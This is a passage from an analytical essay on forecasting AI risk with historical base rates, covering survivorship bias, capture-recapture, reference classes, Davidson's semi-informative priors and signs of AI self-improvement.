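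The figures 0.03% and 4% are different averages of the same estimates. An ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while a geometric average, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, is about 0.1%. High estimates dominate the ordinary average, and very low ones pull the geometric average down sharply. In Freitas-Groff's data, the choice of average alone changes the estimated risk of extinction more than a hundredfold.

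He describes the work as a rough, non-academic exercise that depends on many subjective judgements, and he encourages readers to adjust his numbers. Neither of his two outcomes exactly matches a permanent catastrophe. Extinction doesn't include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, and AI control of resources could in theory be good for people. He expects the chance of a permanent catastrophe to lie between the two ranges. He thinks the exercise shows that the risk can't be dismissed as pure speculation, though the odds of disaster are less than even in most of his classes.

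### Why survivors always find a clean record

If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count inventions. Suppose many worlds each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction in safe worlds and a 30% chance in dangerous ones. About 90% of the safe worlds survive all ten, compared with 3% of the dangerous ones. But a researcher in any surviving world will find ten technologies and no extinctions, so she can't tell from that record alone which kind of world she lives in.

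A good reply to this is that if the two kinds of world were equally common to begin with, survivors in safe worlds outnumber survivors in dangerous ones by about 32 to one, so her survival suggests that her world is safe. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a man who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The man could never have observed his own death, but he still has reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about when people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way. Anyone who rejects the reply should give Freitas-Groff's clean record much less weight than his formula does.

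Freitas-Groff raises the problem for natural risks such as asteroids. He thinks it matters less for recent man-made dangers, which have had little time to kill off observers. It also matters less for harms that leave survivors to record them, so people can count chemical disasters, pandemics that killed millions, and other species that humans wiped out. Counting near misses would help too, though a near miss is harder to define than an extinction.

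### Technologies that people held back

Some feared technologies do little harm because people decide not to use them. AI Impacts has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", which are technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has surveyed cases of technological restraint. Both projects respond to the common claim in AI debates that somebody will always build a technology if it is profitable or powerful enough.

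One clear case is enough to refute that claim. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Sweden could probably have built nuclear weapons but chose not to.

Many other cases are less clear because it is hard to show that the technology would have been profitable. John Graham, a critic of precaution, blames precautionary thinking for the halt in building American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. If nuclear power had stopped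 being profitable, utilities had little incentive to build more plants anyway.

Food irradiation is a better candidate for a restrained technology. The American government estimated that its benefits would be more than twice its costs, and that irradiating just 10% of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. But many observers think the main obstacle was that shoppers didn't want irradiated food. Anyone compiling a list of restrained technologies has to decide whether weak demand caused by fear counts as restraint.

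A list of successful restraint can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts. For example, several major powers agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but their armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The American plan for international control of nuclear technology also failed in the 1940s. If a researcher lists 50 successes, the success rate could be 50%, if there were also 50 failures, or 5%, if there were 950.

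Some successes may be missing as well as failures, because scientists may quietly drop a dangerous idea before anyone else hears of it, leaving almost no record. Successes can also be temporary. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving new uses until the early 1980s, when they allowed irradiation of spices. A researcher listing restrained technologies in 1980 would have had good reason to include food irradiation, but might have left it out ten years later.

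## Which biases remain after the cases have been listed?

Besides dangerous ideas that scientists quietly dropped, lists of technologies omit many failed products, devices that armies kept secret, and inventions from places where nobody published a trade journal. A count based on such lists usually makes new technologies look more successful and more Western than they were.

### How many cases are missing?

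Ecologists can estimate how many animals live in a forest without seeing all of them. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. This method, *capture-recapture*, also works with two lists. Suppose one list has 60 technologies, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The second list includes a third of the technologies on the first. If it also includes a third of all technologies, there must be 150:

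population = first list × second list ÷ cases on both = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists name 90 different technologies between them, so 60 are missing from both.

The estimate is right only if a technology on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives a medical example where this fails. People who test positive for hepatitis A tend to go to hospital, so the same patients appear in both the test and hospital records. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Compilers who copy from each other cause the same error. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) points out that even lists compiled separately can be dependent if some cases are easier to find than others.

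Fame could make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are 40 famous technologies and 600 obscure ones. The first compiler finds 30 of each kind, and the second finds 25 of each. On average, their lists will share about 19 famous technologies and one obscure one, so the formula still gives 150, although the true number is 640.

In their surveys of sudden technological jumps, AI Impacts covered 21 areas of technology and Nuño Sempere covered 50 technologies, and eight appeared in both. If the lists were independent random samples, that overlap would imply a total of about 131 technologies, which is implausibly low when patents alone fall into 1,757 domains. Patent domains and technologies are different units, but the most likely explanation for the low estimate is that both lists favour well-known inventions.

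One remedy is to estimate the numbers of famous and obscure cases separately. In the invented example, this gives the right answers on average, 40 and 600. But the estimate for obscure cases depends on a tiny overlap between the lists. The formula gives 750 if the lists share one obscure technology and 375 if they share two.

Another remedy is to report a range. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows that the lists can't determine a single number without an assumption about how they depend on each other, but even a weak assumption can give a useful range. For example, if technologies on the first list are between one and four times as likely as the others to be on the second, the lists of 60 and 50 cases imply a population of between 150 and 420.

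*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests that when some cases are easier to record than others, researchers estimate only the number of cases whose chance of being recorded is above some threshold, instead of the total. For technologies, that might mean every product that a trade journal had a reasonable chance of reporting. The estimate would exclude secret weapons, but readers would know they were excluded.

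### How far off could a small sample be?

Even a perfect list gives an uncertain answer if researchers can study only a few cases from it. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. If those trends were a random sample, a standard formula would show how far chance could have moved the figure:

interval = [p + z² ÷ (2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ (4n²))] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 19% to 47%. With four times as many trends and the same share, it would run from 25% to 39%.

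Estimates for small groups within the sample are much less certain. None of the six measures of product performance had a large jump, but a group of six would have no large jumps at least one time in twenty even if the true rate were as high as 39%.

The interval also doesn't account for the error from choosing trends that seemed likely to jump. If trends with a large, robust jump were three times as likely as other trends to be included in the collection, the true share would be about 13%, well below the bottom of the interval.

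### Trends that share a cause

The formula for the interval treats every trend as separate evidence, but one event can produce jumps in more than one trend. AI Impacts counts two jumps from the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which set records for both passengers and military payloads because the aircraft was a converted bomber.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent cases would carry the same information:

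effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of trends per area, and r is the correlation between trends in the same area. With 38 trends in 21 areas, m is about 1.81. If r is 0.5, the effective number is 38 ÷ (1 + 0.81 × 0.5), or about 27. The interval then widens to between 17% and 50%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. If trends in the same area always behaved identically, the effective number would be 21, one for each area. The formula also assumes that each area has about the same number of trends. AI Impacts has several trends for the heights of structures and only one for many other areas, so the true effective number is probably somewhat lower than the formula gives.

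Different areas can also share causes. The Manhattan Project produced both the jump in explosives and the argon flash lamps, which AI Impacts puts roughly 1,000 years ahead of the trend in brightness. This dependence makes the estimated share look more precise than it is, though it doesn't push the estimate up or down on average. A researcher can reduce the problem by counting whole areas or events instead of trends.

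### Would another researcher get the same answer?

AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it measured them against one straight line. It found four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it divided the same records into several straight lines. Bridge spans had eight jumps of more than ten years, but only five remained after slight changes to the trend.

Less visible choices can also bias the results. According to its methodology, AI Impacts calculates the past rate of progress from the first and last values in a period, without fitting a line through the values between them. If the last value before an invention was unusually low, the old trend looks slower and the invention looks like a bigger jump.

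Researchers have tested how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same data and question. In the best-known study, 29 teams analysed data on football referees and came to different conclusions. According to *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), the differences came from how the teams set up the problem, such as which other factors they adjusted for, and were not explained by expertise or prior beliefs. In a later study, 73 teams worked on a question about immigration, and their estimates also varied substantially, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026).

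*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is more informative than studies of a single hand-picked question because its organisers drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse each one.

| Outcome of the reanalysis | Share |
|---|---|
| Nearly the same size of effect as the original | 34% |
| Same size of effect, with a tolerance four times as wide | 57% |
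| Same conclusion | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

Researchers who reanalysed these studies rarely reversed a finding, but they often disagreed about its size. Disagreement about size is a problem for base rates, because a base rate is a numerical estimate. These researchers also started from existing data. People surveying technologies would have more room to disagree, because each would also have to choose the cases.

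Averaging many teams' answers doesn't create new evidence about the world. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns against treating those answers like separate experiments, because they all depend on the same data. AI Impacts' collection would still contain only 38 trends if 29 teams analysed it.

AI systems have made these exercises much easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, AI analysts repeatedly tested the same hypotheses on three datasets, and their conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported often differed between runs. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts checked 579 published findings for choices that might change the result. They flagged 55 findings, but only one analyst noticed the problem in 41 of those cases, so a single automated check would have missed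 many of them. A flag is also weak evidence of a mistake. An expert examined five of the most serious cases raised by general coding agents and found that four needed only limited qualifications.

### Older cases and missing records

The further back a survey goes, the more it depends on who could write and which documents survived. A dispute about Seshat, a database of past societies, shows how badly this can distort a result. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used the database to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies reached about a million people.

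*Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 490 of the 801 observations on belief in these gods, or 61%, were marked "unknown". Whitehouse's team had treated every unknown as a known absence. Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, many without writing. In Hawaii, for example, the belief's first appearance was dated to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote it down. When Beheim and colleagues removed the unknowns, the result reversed, and belief in moralizing gods came before the growth in complexity. Moving each first appearance back by one century also reversed the result.

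Whitehouse's team retracted the paper and corrected the coding. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) reports that a larger database and a different statistical method still support the original conclusion. The historical question remains in dispute, but surveys of technology could make similar coding errors. A researcher who codes "no record of harm" as "no harm" will make old technologies look safer than they were, and one who treats the first surviving record as the first use will date inventions too late.

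Recent cases have other gaps, since right truncation makes adoption lags look short and right-censored leads have only a known minimum.

Old and new cases may also differ because the world changed. Builders in ancient Egypt had no research laboratories or stock markets, so it isn't obvious how much we can learn about AI companies from their record. AI Impacts gives an average rate of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps when each trend counts equally. Pooling the years of all trends gives a rate of about 0.02%, but AI Impacts cautions that thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence this figure. Restricting a survey to the last two centuries would make the cases more comparable but leave fewer of them.

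### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rules fixed in advance | Rules adjusted to suit the result | A poor rule applied consistently |
| Random draw from a list | Bias in picking cases from the list | Gaps in the list, and chance |
| Blind coding | Judgements influenced by the known outcome | Cases that coders recognise anyway |
| Weighting | Known over-representation of some groups | Groups with few cases or none |
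| Several independent lists | Some of the gaps in each list | Cases that every list misses |
| Publishing negative cases | Collections made up only of striking results | Cases nobody investigated |
| Sensitivity table | Hidden dependence on one metric or threshold | Errors common to every row |

I think a random draw offers the most benefit for the effort of these. It takes little work once a list exists, and it would make the interval for a sample of 38 valid. Someone studying sudden jumps could draw 100 entries from the Swedish trade-journal database, decide in advance which measures to use, and report every result.

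Weighting can help when a random draw isn't possible, but it often replaces bias with noise. Suppose a collection has 30 famous technologies, 12 of which jumped, and ten obscure ones, one of which jumped. The raw share that jumped is 33%. If only 5% of all technologies are famous, the weighted share is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11.5%. Most of that figure comes from a single jump among ten obscure cases, and the 95% interval for the obscure share runs from about 2% to 40%.

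AI Impacts publishes the suggestions it left out of its collection, including around fifty it had not finished investigating, so readers can calculate the extremes. If each of the fifty became one trend and none had a large, robust jump, the share of trends with such a jump would fall from 32% to 14%. If all fifty had one, the share would rise to 70%. Investigating even ten of them, chosen at random, would narrow that range considerably.

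Whoever judged which of AI Impacts' jumps were robust presumably knew which ones came from famous inventions. It would be fairly easy to add blind coding, in which several people judge the same graphs with the names and dates removed.

### Can AI build better lists?

Cost has often determined which technologies researchers count. In the mid-2000s, Jochen Streb and colleagues wanted a database of German patents from 1877 to 1932, but there were more than half a million and they couldn't afford to type them all in. They kept only the patents that their owners had renewed for at least ten years, about 10%, which selected for successes.

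Griesshaber and Streb (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to read the printed registers instead. They extracted 306,070 patents from 1877 to 1918, successful or not, at an estimated cost of less than 1/200 of what research assistants would have charged. To measure errors, they checked the output for 41 randomly chosen pages against a version that their assistants had corrected until they could find no more mistakes. The models' output matched 99.49% of the patent entries, and the assistants' first attempt matched 98.05%. On the details within each entry, the assistants did slightly better overall (95.77% against the models' 95.07%), but the models were more accurate on patent numbers, places and dates.

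The researchers had also used those 41 pages to improve their instructions to the models, so the error rate is probably higher on the other 9,500 or so. They describe five notable errors by the software in 1,385 entries, including made-up words and missing text. At that rate, the whole database would contain about 1,100. In one of the five, the model replaced *Versteinung* (turning to stone) with *Verkoksung* (coking), a plausible word that could put the patent in the wrong technology. Errors also rose with the switch to Gothic type in 1894, and a researcher who didn't know this might mistake the effect of the new typeface for a change in German invention.

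Historians have had similar results with other sources. *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data* (2025) covers the spread of motor vehicles in the early twentieth century and tests its pipeline on a held-out sample. Griesshaber and Streb report that statistical analyses of the pipeline's data and the hand-checked data gave indistinguishable results.

*The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated methods with a manual transcription of about 290,000 entries on American physicians. For the 1921 edition, a language model that read the page images recovered 94% of the manual records. A conventional program with rules written by AI coding agents recovered 97%, and the two combined recovered 98%. Processing cost about €0.03 a page, compared with €14.70 for manual transcription.

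These percentages measure agreement with the manual version, which has errors of its own, and they can't reveal entries that both people and machines missed. The errors also aren't independent, because the directory lists physicians under the name of their town, and one misread heading can put everyone below it in the wrong town.

Judging whether an invention was a breakthrough is much harder than copying a patent's date, and even small error rates in such judgements can badly distort a count of rare events. Suppose 50 of 1,000 technologies made a sudden jump, and a model correctly classifies 95% of those 50 and 95% of the other 950. It will find about 48 of the real jumps but also report about 48 false ones, raising the estimated base rate from 5% to 9.5%.

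*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors like these lead to wrong conclusions. The team had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small ones about half the time. More accurate models did better, so newer ones may too, but even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions. The team could also deliberately produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a handful of differently worded instructions.

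Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and its instructions in advance and have people label some of the cases. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the team mixed human and machine labels without correcting for the machine's errors. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they caused many more real effects to be missed.

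Using several models to classify the cases doesn't make up for a lack of human coders. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instructions for AI programming tools, three models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. If models share a misunderstanding, a majority vote among them won't correct it.

Hindsight bias is harder to remove from a model than from a person. *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026) used a language model to code the features of ancient scripts in order to study how fast they changed. The model's training data included the dates of the scripts, which might have influenced its coding. Two people who didn't know the dates therefore coded 40 scripts independently, and agreed closely with the model. A survey of technologies could use the same check, though it would be difficult to find coders unfamiliar with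 well-known technologies such as the aeroplane.

Models may also be least reliable where existing lists are weakest. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), which compares five tests of historical knowledge, finds that language models perform far worse on global history than on Western history. A researcher who uses a model to add non-Western technologies to a list should therefore check a larger share of those entries by hand than of the Western ones.

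## Can any class of past technologies stand for AI?

Even with a complete list of past technologies, obscure failures included, a forecaster would still have to decide whether AI belongs on it. AI is software, a general-purpose technology, a military tool, a goal that scientists have pursued for seventy years, and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent. Each description puts AI in a different reference class with a different base rate, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*. This is why Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk run from almost nothing to one in six.

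Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the reference class problem with a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

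These numbers happen to determine the answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return. The slip is useful because it shows that information about how classes overlap can settle a conflict between them, but nobody has a list of past technologies that were also intelligent agents.

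The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For AI, narrowing the class soon leaves only one member. His rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with Scouts and Canadians. Paul Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that people can often draw a reasonable conclusion even then. But he assumes accurate frequencies for both classes, which AI forecasters seldom have.

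### Does another definition of probability help?

The problem looks like one for people who define probability as frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every major interpretation:

- On the classical view, probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable. Somebody still has to divide up the outcomes. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives one half, and a finer division gives something else.
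- On the logical view, it is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which depends on the evidence and the language used to describe it.
- On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and one event can belong to many set-ups.
- On the subjective view, it is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent beliefs will do, the problem disappears, but so does any guidance. Once beliefs have to respect known frequencies, we have to ask which frequencies.

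Hájek responds by treating conditional probability as basic. The chance that Alfred sneaked in, given that he is a Scout, has a definite value, but the chance that he sneaked in is incomplete without a condition, just as the distance to Paris is incomplete without a starting point. Two forecasters who put the risk from AI at 1% and 10% may therefore both be right about different conditional probabilities. This removes the contradiction, but anyone making a decision still needs to know which probability to use.

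An estimate about AI should condition on everything we know about it. No database holds cases that match all of that, so the estimate has to come from a model or from judgement.

Roth and Tolbert offer more practical help for people who make many predictions. Suppose two models estimate patients' chances of returning to hospital, and for the same 1,000 patients one estimates 20% and the other 60%. If the hospital then counts 300 returns, both models need correcting, the second much more than the first. The patients they disagree about are a reference class, so a large disagreement always exposes an error in at least one model. This method works for repeated questions about AI, such as whether firms meet their adoption plans, but not for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

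### Presuming that AI is ordinary

One reason to treat AI like electricity or computing is that the institutions that have to adapt to it also set the pace for those earlier technologies. Another is that people overrate the novelty of their own case, as research on uniqueness bias suggests. The presumption needn't be permanent. Anyone who expects AI to break the pattern only has to produce the evidence, as Flyvbjerg asks of planners who want a smaller uplift.

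In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) adds that history has no examples of a true *singularity*, a break after which the old laws and tools of government stop working. He lists seven events that came closest: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Societies eventually adapted to all of them. He also thinks AI still looks ordinary in some ways, because developers can predict a model's performance reasonably well from the resources that go into it, and progress follows investment. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable, but compares its worst risks to those of nuclear weapons.

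His seven events are memorable precedents, and only survivors could have compiled the list. The Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world, is an odd source of reassurance because the Aztec and Inca empires didn't survive it, even though European states adapted well enough.

AI could closely follow a historical precedent and still transform the economy. Makrehchi credits the Industrial Revolution with breaking the limits on growth that had held for all of earlier history.

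### Rejecting every class

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to argue that firms will adopt AI slowly, but they reject every reference class for the risk that AI wipes out humanity. These views are compatible because many technologies have spread through economies, while nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent machine.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of car-accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurers. Political events are harder to match to past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor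 consider extinction from AI much harder still. In their view, extinct animals and past industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or control it.

A forecaster without a suitable class can sometimes use a good model instead. Scientists, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, which leaves only judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a tournament held in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three quarters of the *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on other questions, put it at 1% or less.

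Track records can't show whom to believe either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answered different questions, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to score higher on a standard logarithmic rule. If they answered the same questions, each would still need roughly 100,000, far more than anyone answers.

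They object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open models, because the citizens who bear the burden deserve a reason they can examine. They have no objection to the forecasts as research or as a help to companies.

This is a strong argument against taking any particular number at face value. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because unreliable evidence undermines a confident estimate of "one in a million" as much as a confident estimate of "one in ten". A government that ignores the estimates still has to choose a policy.

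Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is very high, is also suspicious of reference classes. In his 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he objects to people who invoke the outside view to end a discussion. He allows that replicated experiments that directly address the question might justify stopping. Otherwise, two people can keep repeating their favourite classes to each other forever, which forecasters call reference class tennis. To make progress, they have to explain why one class resembles AI in the ways that matter, which requires discussing how AI works.

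Detailed arguments about how AI works are risky to rely on because they are a form of the inside view. Kahneman's curriculum team also used the inside view, and its forecasts were badly wrong even though his colleagues had good reasons for making them.

### Using several classes

David Manheim, a superforecaster, doubts that there is a single outside view. In *Multitudinous outside views*, he asks how to predict Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price was then $1,800, but it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so its own history was a poor guide. Other carmakers' share prices were a worse one. He would use option prices, which reflect how much investors expect the share price to move.

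He has a similar problem estimating Kim Jong-un's life expectancy. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's father died at 70, his grandfather at 82 and his brother at 46. Perhaps the best class is dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

Manheim concludes that people choose a class using a model of what matters, whether or not they notice. For AI, he guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would choose supposedly game-changing technologies that hadn't yet attracted much capital, while Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, greatly accelerated. AI has since attracted enormous investment, so it no longer fits the class he suggested for Hanson.

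Manheim advises consulting several models. Freitas-Groff did something similar when he reported a range across very different classes. If a conclusion holds in every plausible class, nobody has to decide which class is right. Otherwise, the spread shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

But a set of classes is also a sample that somebody picked. Twenty technologies can form more than a million different groups, and there is no rule for which groups to include or how much weight to give each. When a reader raised the problem of weights, Manheim replied that a better model helps more. For instance, a forecaster who treats a share price as a random walk needs past cases only to estimate how much it fluctuates, so the choice of class matters less. Forecasters of AI could likewise split a broad question into parts and look for a suitable class for each.

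### When is a comparison a reference class?

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' study of jumps, complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now use "outside view" to mean almost anything. He has heard it used for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his lists, "outside views" and "inside views".

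He worries that people trust looser methods because of reference-class forecasting's good reputation, so he wants them to drop the term and name their method. One reviewer thought this was too drastic, since people also misuse words like "truth", and suggested asking them what they mean instead. Either habit would help, because Arup's calculation from 46 finished rail projects shouldn't carry the same label as a hunch that AI doom sounds weird.

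Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argues that people choose most analogies for AI risk because they suggest the desired conclusion. Cotra, for example, compared AI to a baby chimpanzee that seems charming but might attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a friendly young animal can become dangerous, but to show that this is likely, one would have to count how often it happens across all the species people have raised, including dogs.

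Barnett prefers detailed arguments about AI itself. He expects AI systems to fit into society fairly well because people will train them on human data and select them for usefulness, which he calls a simple extension of existing trends. A critic replied that this picture also relies on comparisons, but less openly. Opponents can at least see what to attack in an explicit analogy.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

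Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is perhaps the most explicit attempt to turn several classes into one forecast. It estimates when AGI will arrive using very little information about how AI works. Davidson's introduction to the report sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

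Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. As with Freitas-Groff's harmless inventions, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next one succeeds. In the simplest version, Laplace's *rule of succession*, that chance is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures and no successes.

AI became a field in 1956, so if each year is a trial, 64 had failed by the end of 2020 and the next had a 1.5% chance. But Laplace's rule starts from even odds. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious technology. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, m:

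chance in the next trial = 1 ÷ (m + n)

chance within the next k trials = k ÷ (m + n + k − 1)

Past cases help set the chance of success in the first trial, which is 1/m. Davidson considered four classes: ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to develop, high-impact technologies that researchers are pursuing today, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. For example, if ambitious technologies have a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years of the start of serious work, m is 51, but if the chance is only 5%, m is 951. Davidson favoured a first-trial chance of about 1 in 300, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

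The table applies the formula to calendar years. The last column assumes that no system met his definition by the end of 2025.

| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The choice of class changes the result about sixfold within Davidson's preferred range, while moving the start date ten years earlier would lower the middle estimate only from 4.2% to 4.1%.

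He also counted trials in researcher-years and in computing power. Both were growing quickly, which put more trials into the near future and raised the chance of early success. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. His shorter *Report on semi-informative priors* gives 20% by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson published them 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. AI has improved enormously since then, yet the calendar-year model's forecast has fallen because it counts five more years as failed trials. The model treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt. It would give the same forecast for mind reading if scientists had pursued that since 1956 with equal ambition and no success. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with evidence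 about AI itself.

Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they used to, though they still disagree. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the different definitions the two sources use.

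### How could we tell that AI has left the class?

Makrehchi proposes five tests:

| Test | Sign that AI is still ordinary | Sign that it has departed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple scaling models still predict performance | Forecasts fail abruptly in many areas |
| Self-improvement | Improvements still depend on human oversight | Systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without oversight |
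| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Plentiful computing power and synthetic data remove the limits |
| Social adaptation | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The tests have no numerical thresholds, so two people could look at the same year and disagree about the verdict. The forecasting test could also miss the most important change. If AI sped up its own development smoothly, scaling models might still predict each new system quite well while society changed radically. Failing a test would be a reason to distrust the old base rates, but it wouldn't supply new ones.

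Self-improvement is probably the most useful test, because faster AI research would affect most of the others. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as when engineers used computers to design better computers, so the question is how strong the effect is.

AI companies report that their models are rapidly taking on more of their research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

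Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the work does not meet Makrehchi's test. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) described an independent check in which agents were given the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

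A large share of the work can also mean a modest gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If research speed translated directly into points, research 1.35 times as fast would add about five points a year, or two or three in six months. That is too little to distinguish from the ordinary irregularity of new releases, so the index is not yet enough to confirm or refute a speed-up of this size.

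A longer period of faster growth would be better evidence that AI departs from the pattern of past technologies, but more spending could also produce it. The clearest evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power grew no faster than before.
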